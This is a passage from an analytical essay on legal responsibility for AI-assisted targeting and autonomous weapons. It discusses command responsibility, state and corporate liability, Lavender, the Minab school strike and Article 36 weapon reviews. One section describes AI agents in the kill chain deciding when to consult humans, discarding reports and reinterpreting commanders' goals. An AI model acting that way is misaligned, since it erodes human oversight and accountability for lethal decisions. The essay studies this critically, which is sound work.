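- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to
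- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility appeals to people who worry about AI because, under its "should have known" standard, a court can convict a commander who carelessly failed to learn of subordinates' crimes.

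If the drone's operators committed a war crime by attacking a civilian petrol station, Article 28 applies to their superiors as usual. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Meduza describes attacks in waves, so senior officers could hardly claim they had never heard of the tests. An officer who ordered the strike would be liable for ordering it, even without Article 28.

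The article is of little use if the operators did nothing criminal and only the machine went wrong. A machine cannot form the intent that a war crime requires, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and adapt three traditional duties of command. Training would mean designing, testing and correcting the software. Intervening would mean monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, since punishing software is pointless. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because each has authority over part of what the system does.

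This is a sensible description of careful command, but it would stretch the law a long way. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years before a strike does not have effective control over the weapon in any ordinary sense. Article 28 also requires the subordinate to have committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy think judges can make the change without new rules, but Article 22 of the statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Article 22 does not expressly cover rules about liability for another person's crime, but any defendant would argue that the same caution should apply. A legislature could hold careless commanders to account more directly by making it an offence to deploy a weapon recklessly.

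The proposal would also affect drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which nobody could monitor or override after launch because it had no antenna. If commanders had a duty to be able to intervene, they would breach it by launching such a drone at all, however well it flew.

### What the state owes

A claim against Russia would avoid most of these problems. International law treats the acts of a state's organs, including its army, as acts of the state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party, makes each side in a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If a Russian unit launched the drone, the launch was Russia's act, whatever software guided the drone and even if the crew disobeyed orders or was never identified.

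Claimants also do not generally have to prove that the state intended a violation. Genocide is an exception, because intent is part of its definition, but a state can breach most of its duties in war through carelessness. This does not make it liable under IHL for every civilian death. The duty to take precautions, for example, requires only feasible ones, which may not prevent a death. In this case, claimants could argue that Russia attacked a civilian object, or that it was careless to test experimental guidance in an inhabited city. If a well-tested weapon had instead malfunctioned in an unforeseeable way during an attack on a lawful target, the claim under IHL might not succeed.

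A state that breaches IHL must compensate for the harm, under the same Article 91. Ukraine has a second basis for its claims, because Russia's invasion broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. A state that wages an illegal war owes reparation for the damage it does, in principle even where a particular attack complied with IHL. On this basis, the three families would not need to prove anything about how the drone selected its target. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine, which accepts claims from the relatives of people killed.

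### The companies behind the weapon

The companies that contributed to the strike include Nvidia, which made the computer, and whoever built the drone and its software. The ICC cannot try companies, since it has jurisdiction only over people, but it can try their executives. There are precedents for convicting suppliers. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas used to murder concentration camp prisoners, because he knew what the SS was using it for.

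Similar knowledge would be hard to prove against anyone at Nvidia. The company told Kramer that it sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and start-ups, and does not sell it in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. It also says it cannot track products after sale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after Western countries had restricted such exports. Repeated discoveries give Nvidia good reason to expect that resellers will divert more of its computers, but knowing that some will end up in weapons falls far short of knowingly assisting a particular crime.

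The developers of the targeting software would be easier to prosecute, because somebody decided that it should recognise propane tanks. But military bases have propane tanks too, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the developers knew the drones would attack civilian ones.

Authorities can punish a seller for breaking export controls even if nothing links the sale to a death. Nvidia told Gizmodo that it takes "appropriate action" if it finds that a customer has broken the controls, but neither measure compensates the families.

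In many countries people can sue the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, but this law fits weapons badly because they can cause harm when they work properly. The Molniya hit a wall because of a defect, and without it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station. Manufacturers may also have special protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about.

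Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes liability for companies that build unpredictable weapons and enforceable obligations for states that field them. He criticises the latest report by government experts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons because it assigns no responsibility to technology companies. He also argues that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, liability depends only on what people did before launch. Operators who never saw the target might then escape liability.

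His argument is stronger for the reported swarm near Bakhmut, which left no video, than for Zaporizhzhia, where people had named the destination and investigators say they could read the code. His proposal for companies also needs to specify whether they would be liable without fault and which firms it covers. Liability makes most sense for the firm that trains the targeting software, because that firm can test what the software mistakes for a target, and least sense for the maker of a general-purpose computer that passed through several resellers.

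### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons and doubts that they create a special accountability problem. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Nor does anyone when an ordinary weapon goes off course because of a technical fault. So many deaths that involve no AI already go unpunished. In Heller's view, the accountability gap from autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because machines should misidentify fewer targets, being free of negative emotions and of biases such as clinging to a first impression.

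Marta Bo argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that most armed forces combine people and machines in targeting, so the two are not really competitors, and one error can lead to another. For example, a programmer might assume that fighters often change their phone numbers, and an analyst might later trust a label based on that assumption. If someone is killed as a result, it makes little sense to record the death as either a human or a machine error.

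Bo also questions the expected accuracy, which testers measure on a sample of data that may not resemble the next battlefield. Many states admit that training a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering is still difficult. Armies do not publish good statistics on human targeting errors, so nobody has a human error rate to compare with the machine's.

Bo also replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. Lawmakers chose to criminalise mostly intended harm, and governments often lack the will to investigate the rest. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which the commander blames the intelligence and the intelligence staff blame the commander. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures that somebody could have corrected. AI adds people to the process, and so more opportunities to pass on the blame. Bo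 also warns that the wrong person may be blamed. After some air accidents, investigators and courts kept focusing on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

Heller's argument establishes that when an autonomous weapon kills someone and nobody is punished, this does not by itself prove that autonomy was the reason. Critics also need to say what would have happened with a human pilot. In Zaporizhzhia, the outcome would probably have been much the same. If a pilot had steered the drone at the same tanks and hit the same wall, a court would still have to decide whether the station was a lawful target and whether the attackers had taken precautions.

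But Heller has not established that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, and Bo gives good reasons why nobody can yet tell. Those reasons also limit Bo's own case, because if human and machine errors are hard to separate and nobody has counted the human ones, it is equally hard to prove that AI has enlarged the gap.

Bo's most persuasive argument is that human soldiers are a poor standard of comparison if they already escape accountability too easily. Someone decided to test the drone over a city and to aim it at a place where people buy fuel. Its crash into a wall looks like the kind of technical accident Heller has in mind, but an inquiry that stopped at the navigation error would miss both decisions.

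### Missing rules and unenforced rules

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes of an "enforcement gap", but some of what he describes is a gap in the rules. One test is whether a court could decide who was liable if the state concerned opened its files and handed over everyone involved. If the court could, the rules were adequate and the failure was in enforcement.

The Zaporizhzhia strike mostly passes this test. With Russia's cooperation, judges could find out who chose the petrol station, what they knew about it and who approved the experiment. Without that cooperation, the ICC cannot arrest suspects in Russia because it has no police force. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs Russia's consent to rule on such a claim. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear it because Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September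 2022. The Register of Damage can record the families' claims but cannot pay them. These obstacles would be the same if a pilot had flown the drone.

The hypothetical drone that mistakes a van for an army truck is a harder case. If the army had taken proper care with the drone, the International Criminal Court would probably have nobody to convict, even with access to every record, and the army might not have breached international humanitarian law. Lawmakers could accept that result as an accident of war, as they do when a careful soldier makes the same mistake, or they could at least require states to compensate civilians harmed by autonomous weapons, regardless of fault.

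Governments have accepted such a rule for space objects, another dangerous technology. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for any damage a space object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would help the family in the van if the responsible state had joined it and was willing to pay.

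## When a person approves a strike without deciding it

An officer using a decision-support system can approve a strike without deciding on it, so having an identifiable person approve each strike may resolve fewer of these problems than it seems to. To decide, the officer has to weigh the reasons for and against the strike and be able to say no, whereas approval may take only a click. Sparrow's fighter pilot, who trusts the software's icons, is in this position.

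### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Governments have never agreed on what it means, and some avoid it. Negotiators in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have put "context-appropriate human judgment and control" into their draft instead, as Davidovic notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). (The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

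People want a human in the kill chain for different reasons. Some think it makes weapons safer, some want to be able to trace responsibility to a person, and others are concerned with human dignity. Davidovic proposes a minimum that would serve most of these purposes: someone's judgement must be a key part of the explanation, and of the justification, for what happened. To meet it, the person who approves a strike needs four things:

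- **Information** about the target itself, beyond the software's verdict on it
- **Understanding** of how the system arrives at its recommendations and where it tends to go wrong
- **Time** to compare the recommendation with the evidence
- **Authority to refuse**, in practice as well as on paper.

Suppose an officer has twenty seconds for each target, and the software identifies a truck near a town as a rocket launcher and recommends striking it. The officer sees an image with a box around the truck, a label and a suggested aircraft. In twenty seconds, the officer would have time to notice if the box were around a school bus instead, but could not find out when a satellite took the image, read the intercepted message behind the label or call the analyst who knows the area.

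The officer would have to understand the system beforehand. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed since, so those figures don't show how accurate it is now. But an officer who doesn't know the current figures cannot tell how far to trust a yellow box.

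Time pressure also weakens an officer's authority to refuse. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If refusing a target requires an explanation and delays the queue, but approving one does not, the officer has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the target.

So this officer can catch little more than a gross error. Twenty seconds is enough for some decisions, though. A ship's crew under missile attack on the open sea may need to know only that something very fast is coming towards them. It takes much longer to establish that a particular man is a fighter.

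### Lavender in Gaza

The twenty-second figure comes from reporting on the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

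The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. One officer reported spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Wrongly marked people reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

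The officers also said that commanders allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people set the number that contributed most to the deaths, and did so before anyone looked at a particular target.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one.

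The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, since a database that combines intelligence on suspected militants could also rank them. The main disagreement is over whether analysts examined each name. The army's statement describes what its rules require, while the six officers describe what they say people did. The officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous, and no outsider has been able to check them against the army's approval records. Those records would settle much of the dispute if they show how long each review took and how often reviewers refused approval.

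If the officers are right, the army could have reviewed the names more carefully. Reviewing 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each it would take 18,500 hours, which is less than five weeks' work for a hundred analysts. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 people would have been on the list wrongly. Whoever chose the faster review is more responsible for those errors than the officer who carried it out.

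### Experiments on following a machine's advice

More time would help only if people used it to question the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite other evidence against it. Psychologists have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from software.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested deference to AI with more than 500 civilians in two experiments, the first with students in a laboratory and the second online. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again, unmarked, and had to say whether it was enemy or civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. The robot's advice was random, and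 the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time but their final ones only about half the time, so the robot's advice had cancelled out the benefit of what they remembered. Showing the robot on a screen instead of in person made no difference, and participants trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more.

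The participants had no military training, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The task also made them unsure of their own memory, which is when it makes most sense to listen to someone else. An analyst with a clear image and years of experience might be harder to sway. But targeting staff often work with poor evidence, and they have more reason than these participants to assume that somebody has tested their software.

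Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. People's responses to the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly tested.

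This complicates any claim that people simply obey machines. It also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it moves staff from distrusting AI to trusting it too much. However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through training.

Only one of the three main experiments tested people from the armed forces. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI system, and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the systems' advice influenced their decisions. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either system, even though they still made the choice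 themselves.

In the morally difficult cases, the cadets scored higher on an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an effect. So they had not simply stopped noticing that they were acting. A person who feels less responsible is no less responsible, but may take less care.

Military life may affect a person's sense of agency even without AI. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), cadets and privates could give a "victim" painful electric shocks for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. The results suggest that a strict hierarchy can weaken the sense of agency, but officer training may counteract this. An army therefore has some influence over whether its officers feel able to refuse bad recommendations.

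A later field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, found more scepticism. It compared a robot adviser with a human one on military dilemmas in which saving more lives conflicted with moral principles. Participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. One called the system "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice.

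People might well resist a machine's moral advice but still accept its factual labels, such as what a building is. That would be a problem in targeting, where the machine mostly supplies such facts and the moral judgement depends on them. The study also relied partly on participants' written explanations of their reasons, and people who defer to a machine may not notice they are doing so.

### The school in Minab

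On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170. A UN fact-finding mission put the number at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Published accounts largely agree that the error began with an outdated entry in the US target database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images showed new walls, a separate entrance and a playground. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*,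 which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

The role of AI is in dispute. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed a common human failing in war. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion after talking to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years, and said that the military at that time used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

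In September Bloomberg gave a different account, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that they described a chain of failures, including "compressed targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems". According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven used the old record and included the school in its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site.

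These accounts are compatible if the earlier one explains why the database was wrong, for which people were clearly at fault, and the later one explains why nobody caught the error before the launch. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke after it had gathered more evidence, so their version deserves more weight on why the error was missed. They did not report that Maven ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

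Nobody outside the government can settle the matter yet. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used within Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

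The UN mission resolved none of this, but it found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. Lotz reports that the suspected war crime was launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming an attack on a civilian object. The duty to verify applied in either case, whether the recommendation came from Maven or from a soldier working without AI.

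Slower planning might not have saved the school, since staff had missed the error in repeated reviews over the years, when they were under no such time pressure. But a campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day attacks one every 86 seconds on average, and Maven had reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, leaving less time to compare an old image with a new one. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who now studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily "lead to outsized problems".

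### The moral crumple zone

Somebody may eventually take the blame for Minab. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a common way of misplacing blame. She argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb it, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

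One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. They misread the aircraft's behaviour and made serious mistakes. But automation had also left pilots with less practice in flying by hand, and it returned control to them just when unreliable airspeed readings made the aircraft harder to fly.

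The officer with twenty seconds is in a similar position. If the truck turns out to be carrying a family, the record will show who approved the strike, but it is less likely to show who set the pace, who decided how much evidence the screen would display, or who left the unit short of staff. In H. L. A. Hart's terms, the officer has role responsibility for checking the target but lacks the means to do it, and it would be unfair to put all the blame on the officer.

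This does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. Elish's argument is about people with limited control, so anyone who relies on it has to show that the control was limited. An officer who had an hour and a recent photograph to check the target, but used neither, is negligent. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

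Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the strike. After Minab, as Albergotti observes, critics were quick to blame the AI, which cannot be held responsible. President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". Both responses draw attention away from the people who left two databases unconnected and cut the team that looked for schools.

### Aids that raise doubts

Minab also supports the view that AI can improve human judgement. Albergotti's sources argued that software would probably have avoided this error, since comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the walls. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A program could run such checks on thousands of buildings overnight, which no analyst has time to do.

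People also make terrible errors without AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed the overwhelmed crew. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. If the crew had trusted the computer more, everyone on the airliner might have survived.

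In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire on the wrong location as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all seemed to confirm that the position was the enemy's, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks a system that could flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

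Ramos had information, experience and the authority to refuse, and was still wrong. Meaningful control makes it fair to ask a person to answer for their decision, but it does not guarantee that the decision will be good.

The experiments do not refute the case for AI aids either. Holbrook and colleagues gave people random advice, so deferring to it was bound to make them less accurate. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, participants who always followed it would have raised their accuracy from 70% to 90%. But their approval would have added nothing, because they would have made exactly the same errors as the robot. A human check is worth having only if the person catches some of the machine's errors.

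That is a reason to prefer software that flags reasons to doubt a target over software that only proposes more targets. The US military has moved some way in this direction. After the school strike, it worked with Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official database by itself.

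In flight simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with an automated aid missed more of the problems it failed to report than people without one did. An officer who knows that Maven checks for schools may similarly take the absence of a warning as proof that there is no school.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures can repeat the error faster. Lewis said militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Tools that help prevent such harm are therefore possible, but an army that buys software to find more targets should not expect it to catch false assumptions as well.

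### When AI agents prepare the choice

Older targeting software looks for what its developers specified. An AI agent built on a large language model can take an instruction in ordinary words, plan the steps, use other tools to carry them out and revise the plan as it goes. In Davidovic's example, a commander tells the agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and instructs it to find out which. The agent might search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes, send a drone for a closer look and report the most likely truck.

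Davidovic argues that the qualities that make such agents attractive also move judgement away from people:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a human.
- **Interpretation.** It decides what conflicting reports mean. If a drone shows four vehicles and an intercepted fuel order suggests a different number, it might treat the mismatch as a clue or dismiss it.
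- **Goal-directed planning.** It breaks a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it is partly restating what the commander wanted.
- **Memory.** It may accept weaker evidence today because of something it recorded last week, which the officer may not know about.

All this happens before the officer sees anything. When software draws a yellow box around a truck in an image, an analyst can at least look at the truck and disagree. But an agent may present three options, with reasons, after discarding a fourth and the report that supported it. Giving the officer half an hour instead of twenty seconds would then help less than it seems, because the officer would spend the extra time studying the agent's version of events.

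Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. There is no public evidence, for instance, that Lattice, a battle-management system from the defence company Anduril, is built around a language model. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for tools that let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

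Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Testing can support control over a weapon that does one predictable thing, but it supports much less control over an agent that reinterprets its task in each new situation, because the intentions of its developers and commander may not explain why it picked one truck over another. Davidovic also considers the objection that people could supervise the agent as it works, and replies that it would process too much information too quickly for anyone to follow without a second AI system, which would also have to interpret the evidence.

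A harder objection is that commanders have always depended on other people's summaries. No general in the Second World War read every intercepted message, and staff officers, like AI agents, discard reports and frame options. But staff officers are people, so the result still comes from human judgement, and someone can question them afterwards or hold them to account. When an AI agent does their work, the general's approval may be the only human judgement left.

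Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles in lethal settings, now or in the foreseeable future. The argument is strongest for moving targets, where nobody has time to recheck the evidence. It is weaker for fixed targets such as buildings, because an analyst could still open the latest satellite image after an agent recommends a strike, see a playground and take the building off the list.

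## What a legal review of a weapon checks and what it leaves out

A government chooses the software that proposes targets long before an officer has twenty seconds to approve one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires most states to check new weapons at that earlier stage. This is one of the few IHL duties that apply in peacetime.

### What Article 36 requires

When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. The drafters did not define the key terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) works out what those terms mean for AI.

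A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence against the adversary. Sensors and software count as part of the weapon if they are integral to it. Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, treats Israel's entire Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because the process from identifying a rocket to firing at it is uninterrupted. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". A method is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or sending out swarms of AI-guided drones.

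The treaty lets each state decide who reviews a weapon. Some states have standing committees, but a single official can do the review, and in principle so can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could do this for complex AI, because the reviewer has to understand test results, consult engineers and know bodies of law besides IHL.

A state's duty to conduct a legal review begins as soon as it studies a weapon. A fairly light check is enough at that stage, but the duty becomes more demanding as development proceeds. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review even if the seller's government has already approved the weapon.

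More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Turkey have not, so Article 36 binds them only if it is also customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. One argument for treating it as custom is that so many states have accepted the duty, and that an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets already contained a similar one. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, it is hard to tell whether they are following custom or only the treaty. Many states may not conduct reviews at all. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 were known to do so.

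Israel and the United States are the only states outside the treaty known to review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel recommends reviews but does not call them a customary duty. Buchan derives a narrower obligation from every state's customary duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. On this view, even the United States must check a weapon before fielding it, but it need not start the review at the study stage or consider law other than IHL.

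### A target-ranking tool under review

Suppose a state that has joined the protocol wants to buy an AI tool for its targeting staff. The tool combines drone images, intercepted calls and phone records, and every morning it gives officers a list of buildings to strike, most valuable first. An officer must approve each strike. The vendor retrains the software every month on new data from the front.

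The reviewer first has to decide whether Article 36 applies. The tool is not a weapon by itself, since it fires nothing, but by Buchan's test it is a means of warfare because officers use it to find things to attack. This is so even if the vendor describes it as office software for analysts, and even though a person makes the final decision. Buchan reaches the same conclusion about Lavender and two related Israeli systems, Gospel (which identifies buildings as targets) and Where's Daddy? (which tracks people to their homes). Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

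An army could turn a language model into a targeting aid without noticing. A model bought to summarise reports becomes one as soon as an officer asks it which building in the reports matters most. This may not involve a new contract, so there may be no obvious prompt for a review. A country's review process might also be narrower than the treaty requires. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so it might never examine a tool like this one.

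If Article 36 applies, the reviewer checks whether the law bans the weapon outright. No treaty specifically bans software that ranks targets. General rules ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because they cannot be aimed at a particular military objective or because their effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Advisory software is unlikely to break these rules, because an officer can use its list to aim at a barracks, and the effects on the ground depend on the bomb. The tool would probably fail only if its ordinary output was unlawful, for instance if it listed every house where an adult man lived.

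The reviewer then considers how the army will use the tool. Reviewers must assess a weapon's normal or expected use, but not its possible misuse. For an advisory tool, the expected use includes what people will do with the advice. The vendor's manual might call for officers to spend half an hour on each building, while the army's plan requires five officers to approve 500 strikes a day. At half an hour per strike, each officer would need 50 hours a day. The reviewer should treat the plan as the expected use, because it shows how little checking there will be. But the army may not write that plan until years after the review, when it is already at war.

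Performance data raise further problems. Buchan gives four reasons why good test results may not settle whether an AI system can be used lawfully:

- Developers cannot always explain why a system behaves as it does, so its record of telling combatants from civilians may be partly luck.
- The training data may be biased, incomplete or artificial, and the system may behave unpredictably in surroundings it has not encountered.
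- A system that goes on learning during use can develop behaviour that nobody tested.
- An enemy can tamper with it, or change how a school bus looks so that the software takes it for a military vehicle.

Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system severely or reject it.

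Even accurate figures can mislead. Suppose tests show that the tool lists 90% of the military buildings it examines and wrongly lists only 1% of the civilian ones. The quality of its list still depends on where the army uses it.

| | A town far from the fighting | A front-line district that most civilians have left |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Military objectives among them | 100 | 5,000 |
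| Military objectives on the list | 90 | 4,500 |
| Civilian buildings on the list | 99 | 50 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 52% | 1% |

In the town, the software classifies almost 99% of buildings correctly, yet more than half of the buildings on its list are civilian. International humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to judge whether officers could catch the mistakes in the time they have. The best evidence would come from tests in which officers use the tool, since people in experiments have often followed a machine's bad advice.

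The reviewer can also approve the tool with conditions, because Article 36 covers weapons that would be unlawful only in some circumstances. Buchan's example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that recognises combatants well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. For the target-ranking tool, the conditions might limit officers to fixed buildings, districts that civilians have largely left, and images less than a week old.

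A reviewer who approves a weapon with conditions still leaves a lot to the commander, because distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack, which the reviewer cannot know in advance. Buchan thinks a reviewer of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders that striking people at home risks excessive civilian harm, require a careful assessment before each attack, and have commanders consider waiting or using a smaller bomb. Buchan does not argue that the reviewer should have refused to approve the system, although it leads attackers to the places where their targets' families live.

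The warnings also have to reach the people who use the system. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites said that users and their legal advisers must understand the conditions for which a weapon was reviewed. An officer who sees only the morning list cannot know that the reviewer approved the tool for a different kind of district.

A weapon may change after its review, for example when the vendor releases a monthly update. Buchan argues that a state must repeat the review if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks would. Buchan does not think Article 36 requires continuous review, but Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. British policy requires a further review after any change in a system's use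 or capability.

Buchan's distinction is hard to apply to software that learns from data. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that small changes to a dataset or to the training process can significantly change how a model behaves. So nobody can tell whether the monthly update is material without testing it, and the vendor may produce the next version before the tests are finished. If the tool also learned from every strike that officers approved, it might change daily, and there would be no fixed version to test. The army could freeze the software between reviews, but it would then rely on an old model against an enemy that may have changed its camouflage.

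### What a review can prevent

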